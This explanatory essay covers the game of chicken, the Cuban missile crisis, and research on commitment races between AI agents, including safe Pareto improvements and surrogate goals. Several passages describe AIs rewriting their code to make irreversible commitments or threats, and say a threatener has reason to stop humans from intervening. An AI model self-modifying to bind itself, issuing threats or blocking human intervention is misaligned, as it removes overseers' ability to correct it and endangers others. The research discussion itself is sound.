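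Solving the game backwards from the last day shows that the sides that fear war most concede early, so those that remain are increasingly tough. In the last two days, when the danger is greatest, a concession becomes much less likely because the only sides left are those that would lose less than 1.8 in a disaster. If the crisis lasts until Saturday, the chance of disaster on that day is nearly 50%. Over the whole crisis it is nearly 60%.

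Dixit and colleagues call their inputs informed guesses, and the results are no more reliable than those guesses. Other values gave broadly similar results, but a calculation can't establish how dangerous that Saturday was. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later learned how far the leaders had been losing control and decided that senior officials' much higher estimates had been right.

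There is good evidence for that loss of control. On the Saturday, a local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended. Fidel Castro told his anti-aircraft forces to fire on American planes and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. However, the Soviet leadership had decided by 22 October, without the Americans knowing, not to let the crisis lead to war. This fits Reiter's view that leaders in such crises wanted to limit the risk.

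The peaceful ending doesn't show that the risk was low, since even a 60% risk leaves a 40% chance of escaping. Schelling made the same point about Russian roulette, saying that someone who survives one turn shouldn't conclude that it is safe.

Dixit and colleagues add that a side that raises the risk must be able to lower it quickly if the other gives in, a condition that doesn't apply to throwing out a steering wheel. US Air Force general Curtis LeMay wanted to attack Cuba even after Khrushchev had backed down. If Soviet leaders had thought Kennedy couldn't restrain him, they would have had less reason to withdraw the missiles.

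### Ways out

The two truck drivers with dynamite could toss a coin to decide who backs up. The chicken drivers could do the same, or obey a traffic light that favours each of them half the time. One driver then gets +1 and the other −1, so each gets 0 on average and nobody crashes. No police officer has to enforce the result, because B does best by stopping if A goes straight, and A does best by going straight if B stops. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

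Both drivers, though, have to see and accept the signal before they can commit. Suppose the light comes on only after they could have thrown out their wheels. Keeping the wheel is now worth 0 on average instead of −0.1. Each driver therefore throws it out one time in ten, the crash risk is 1%, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.1. They are no better off than with fixed wheels and no light. A driver who gets a red light and still has time to throw out the wheel may also prefer to throw it out.

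Under a rule that B always yields to A, the drivers need no signal. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that this kind of one-sided authority was the only alternative to damaging conflict in their model, even when the parties could pay each other. The rule prevents crashes, but B gets −1 every time and has good reason to challenge it.

Both sides could also agree not to commit. Schelling suggested that bargainers who fear a stalemate agree on secrecy, because negotiators can't stake their reputation on refusing a concession if nobody will hear about it. Kennedy used secrecy in 1962 when he offered to remove American missiles from Turkey a few months later if the Soviet Union did not mention the offer in public. But if A is sure that B will keep the wheel, A can gain 1.1 by throwing out A's wheel. The agreement therefore needs a penalty larger than 1.1, or a custom strong enough to have the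 same effect. Even then, the drivers have to play the ordinary game, with its 1% risk of a crash.

Finally, the drivers could make commitments they can take back. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models bargainers who can give up a demand by accepting a penalty, and finds that those who are familiar with each other agree at once. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times, and the two sides agree late because each waits for the other's commitment to lapse. Unlike people haggling over a house, drivers heading toward each other don't have time to wait.

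A commitment with a heavy penalty for withdrawing can be dangerous even if withdrawal is always possible. Suppose both drivers have made bets that lose them 5 if they swerve. Losing the game is still better than crashing, but swerving now yields −5 or −6, depending on what the other driver does. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight 60% of the time, so they crash in 36% of games.

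## Commitment races among AI agents

There are limits to how firmly people can bind themselves, and they usually know who their opponent is when they do. An AI agent might be able to rewrite its own program so that it could never back down, long before it met an opponent. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could lead to a *commitment race*, in which each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

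The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how the situation arose. If A has thrown out the steering wheel, a consequentialist B swerves, even though A created the danger on purpose. Kokotajlo reasons from there in four steps:

1. Consequentialists are "cowards". They give in to a credible commitment once they learn of it, unless giving in would invite too many further threats.
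2. They are also "bullies". They threaten anyone who they think might give in and won't retaliate.
3. An agent that commits early can therefore control the behaviour of agents that learn about its commitment before making their own. Each agent gains by committing as soon as possible.
4. Agents that commit early know less. Some of their commitments may be foolish, and some may clash with commitments that others made in the same ignorance.

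The agents would all do better if they all learned more before committing, but each one does better by not waiting. Kokotajlo warned that people who build advanced AI and let it modify itself may be setting up a commitment race. He called these "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though in 2020 he added that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about.

### What "first" means

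The outcome of a commitment race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, so the first to commit does not necessarily win. Suppose A throws out its steering wheel at noon and B, not having heard, does the same at one o'clock. Each thinks it was first, and they crash. Schelling describes a similar case, in which a buyer's and a seller's letters cross in the post.

An agent can also learn about a commitment before another agent makes it. If B reads A's program and finds that A will throw out the wheel tomorrow, a consequentialist B already has a reason to yield. B might even predict this by thinking carefully about what a driver like A would do. A human driver can wear a blindfold to avoid seeing A throw out the wheel, but B would have to stop thinking about A to avoid predicting it. Kokotajlo therefore expects pressure on agents to commit before they have thought for long.

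Even agents that only want to defend themselves can come into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about commitment races for a while, and each then modifies itself to punish heavily anyone who bullies it. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

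These standards can be far apart. Suppose A and B have 100 units of energy to divide, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each 50. Because A could use all 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A uses this standard and B uses Nash's, A asks for 67 and B for 50, and each believes its own demand is fair and the other is a bully.

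### What changes for software

Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. An AI might be able to make such commitments by altering its own code. It could also hand a negotiation to another program. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs.

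An AI agent can make a commitment credible by showing its code to an opponent. The opponent still has to be sure that this is the code that will run, and that nobody outside the program will step in. An agent also can't bluff opponents who can predict it in detail. Kokotajlo thinks this matters most in "acausal" bargaining, in which agents that may never have any contact act on their predictions of each other.

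The same abilities help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A program can safely cooperate if it cooperates only with programs committed to the same rule. An AI could also commit to erasing private information after using it, whereas a person can't forget at will. But a criminal who has locked someone's files could similarly commit to returning them after payment, which would make the ransom demand more effective.

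A threat is also more credible if no human can stop it, so anyone making one has a reason to prevent humans from intervening. Even people who can intervene may not do so. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both crew members. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

The time needed for verification can make incompatible commitments more likely. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs a while to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

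### Would capable agents race?

Kokotajlo argues that an AI may make its commitments before it is capable enough to see this danger, because waiting would put it at a disadvantage. This is his reply to the objection that a highly capable AI should be able to see the danger as easily as he did and choose a better commitment. The dangerous stage would be the one in which an AI understands why committing early helps but not how badly it can go wrong. An AI that had never thought about other agents would have no such reason to commit early.

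Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, partly because they care about their reputations. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that will bring the bully back every day. Kokotajlo answers that AIs may be able to make more devastating and more credible threats than people can, and that some may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. An AI may also not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a reputation for weakness. And people do fight ruinous wars, especially where there is no authority above them, so it would not be enough for AIs to do as well as people have.

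Some people think an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other silly arguments that it couldn't hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes they are right but wouldn't rely on it.

How much an agent gains by committing early depends on how many of its opponents will back down. Suppose some drivers go straight whatever happens, and the rest swerve if they see that A has no wheel. For A, meeting a stubborn driver is like meeting one who has also thrown out the wheel, so the same threshold applies, and A does better to keep the wheel if more than about 10.9% of drivers are stubborn. Evolution and culture have given people many defences against bullies, such as anger and a sense of fairness. If AIs have similar defences, a commitment race may never start.

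An AI could also be built to refuse unfair demands. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless it gets $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can agree with a probability just below 5/6. The first agent then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by making the threat. In chicken, this means sometimes driving straight at a car that has no steering wheel. If A does so with probability *r*, B's expected payoff from throwing out the wheel is 1 − 11*r*, compared with −0.1 in the ordinary game. To deter B, A therefore has to go straight more than one time in ten.

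An agent like this isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because it sometimes refuses $4 after the other side has committed to demanding $6, even though taking the $4 is better than accepting a chance of getting nothing. The first step of the argument therefore doesn't apply to it, but it can still end up in conflict. If the other agent sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, the two fail to agree at least one time in six. The refusing agent should still swerve for a boulder rolling down the road, because a boulder can't be deterred. This gives bullies a reason to make themselves appear impossible to deter.

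*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about superintelligent AI, argues that AIs do not need to rush to commit. An AI only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can postpone looking until it has finished thinking. Since each side will commit without seeing the other's commitment, each should make a moderate demand and limit the damage if the demands are incompatible.

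In the post's example, two AIs each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so together they destroy 6% of the pie. Larger demands quickly increase the damage. Under the same rule, two AIs that each demanded 60% would keep 20% each, and two that each demanded two-thirds would keep nothing.

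Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A careful AI might add an exception to its commitment, agreeing to yield to any rigid opponent that became rigid without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged those opponents, but if careful AIs reason this way, agents that commit without thinking about them win, and the race may resume. The author still thought the rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

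### Updateless agents

Some researchers hope that superintelligent AIs will avoid the problem by being *updateless*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if another action looks better now. The usual example is a fair coin tossed by someone who can predict what you will do. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. After heads, paying only loses $100, so a consequentialist refuses, but an updateless agent still pays because paying was the better policy before the toss.

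An updateless driver might keep going straight even after the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, if that policy looked best beforehand. Opponents who can predict this have no reason to throw out their wheels.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. No real agent can work out all the consequences before committing, so it has to decide how long to think, and the race gives it a reason to stop early. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to make this binding.

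Defenders reply that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn everything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Critics agree that it can learn, but point out that its original beliefs determine which facts may change its behaviour. If it lets its move depend on B's, B may exploit this, and if it doesn't, it may crash. Suppose two updateless drivers both start out believing that only 5% of opponents are stubborn. This is below the 10.9% threshold, so each may settle on going straight no matter what. If both do, they will crash even though each sees it coming.

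More intelligence may not help AI agents as much in commitment races as it does elsewhere. A smarter AI is better at finding agreements but also at exploiting them. Its opponents may also have improved just as much, and then it gains no advantage, just as a Go player who improves finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself.

### Making commitments conditional

A *conditional commitment* depends on what the other party does or has committed to. The two AIs that each demand 60% could promise to withdraw if their demands turn out to be incompatible. But others who know that an AI will withdraw can exploit this by demanding more, so the AI may prefer to commit unconditionally, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains in a footnote to its agenda. Conditional commitments work better in the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, whereas in chicken each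 driver wants the other to yield.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents under a rule that makes commitments binding only if everyone agrees. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all choose freely. The agents learn by trial and error to maximise their own rewards, considering how their proposals will affect the others' willingness to commit.

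Zhu and colleagues proved that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In several games with similar conflicts of interest, their agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained by other methods, including some that could sign contracts to pay each other.

The rule could help in chicken too. Suppose that if either driver declines, they play the ordinary game, worth −0.1 to each. If both propose to swerve, they both commit, because each then gets 0. If A proposes to go straight and B proposes to swerve, B declines, because −0.1 is better than −1, so A gains nothing by proposing to go straight. But a driver who can throw out the wheel before the proposals are made doesn't need to negotiate. The experiments couldn't have produced a commitment race, because no agent could bind itself alone.

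### A steering wheel that comes back

The "boomerang" protocol would let agents commit alone but give them time to reconsider. It needs a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, and works as follows:

1. An agent publishes a commitment, and the system records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it.
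3. An agent whose delay ends later may make its decision depend on the decision of one whose delay ends earlier.
4. Anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon can cancel the commitment, so agents have no safe way to prove early that they will stand firm.

Suppose that A publishes "I will go straight" one second into the game, and B publishes the same commitment a second later, before noticing A's. Both have a minute to reconsider. A decides to keep its commitment, and B decides to withdraw if A keeps it. A's commitment becomes binding and B swerves. The drivers still race to publish first, but the one who loses that race can turn.

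This assumes that agents can't easily make faster commitments somewhere else. They might cheat by announcing a decision in public and paying a trusted intermediary to submit it under seal. B could still insist on going straight, hoping that A will swerve. The protocol also goes by clock time, so it can't help two AIs that modified themselves years before they met.

### Making conflict cheaper

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni describes the idea as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before. For example, two AIs could make the same demands as before but agree that, if they can't reach a deal, they will simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting. They don't need to agree on what is fair to do this, but they must trust the simulation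 and be able to bind themselves to its result.

Chicken shows why the agents have to bargain as if nothing had changed. Suppose the drivers could replace the crash with a milder outcome worth only −2 to each. If they still went straight one time in ten, their average payoff would rise from −0.1 to −0.02. But each would now be tempted to go straight more often. In the new mixed equilibrium, they go straight half the time and collide in a quarter of games, and each gets −0.5 on average. The milder outcome makes both drivers worse off unless they can also commit to driving as they did before.

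Another version uses a surrogate goal. In *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk traces this idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. Suppose an AI worries that others will threaten to destroy its factories. It could build a successor that cares slightly more about protecting a worthless statue than about protecting the factories. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the statue, and if they carry out the threat, they destroy nothing that the original AI valued. The successor must be just as willing to give in as the original AI was, or the threatener would be worse off and might stick to threatening the factories.

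An agent may still refuse a safe Pareto improvement if it suspects the other side will use the added safety to demand more. Different agents may also insist on different improvements. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would all choose the same one, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. These results assume, among other things, that each agent can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. They also assume that agents commit independently, though DiGiovanni thinks the main argument may not need this.

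The Center expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that a hasty commitment could rule them out. Developers might also rule them out by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills all the humans, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals, a remedy for rushed commitments, may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

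The Center plans to test whether current language models make such mistakes, for example by recommending irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It intends to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and then to more complex simulated conflicts. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) gives guidance on what should count as a clear failure. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. To test for a commitment race, and not just for bad advice about commitments, researchers would have to let models bind themselves irreversibly, choose when to do it, and learn about each other in the meantime.
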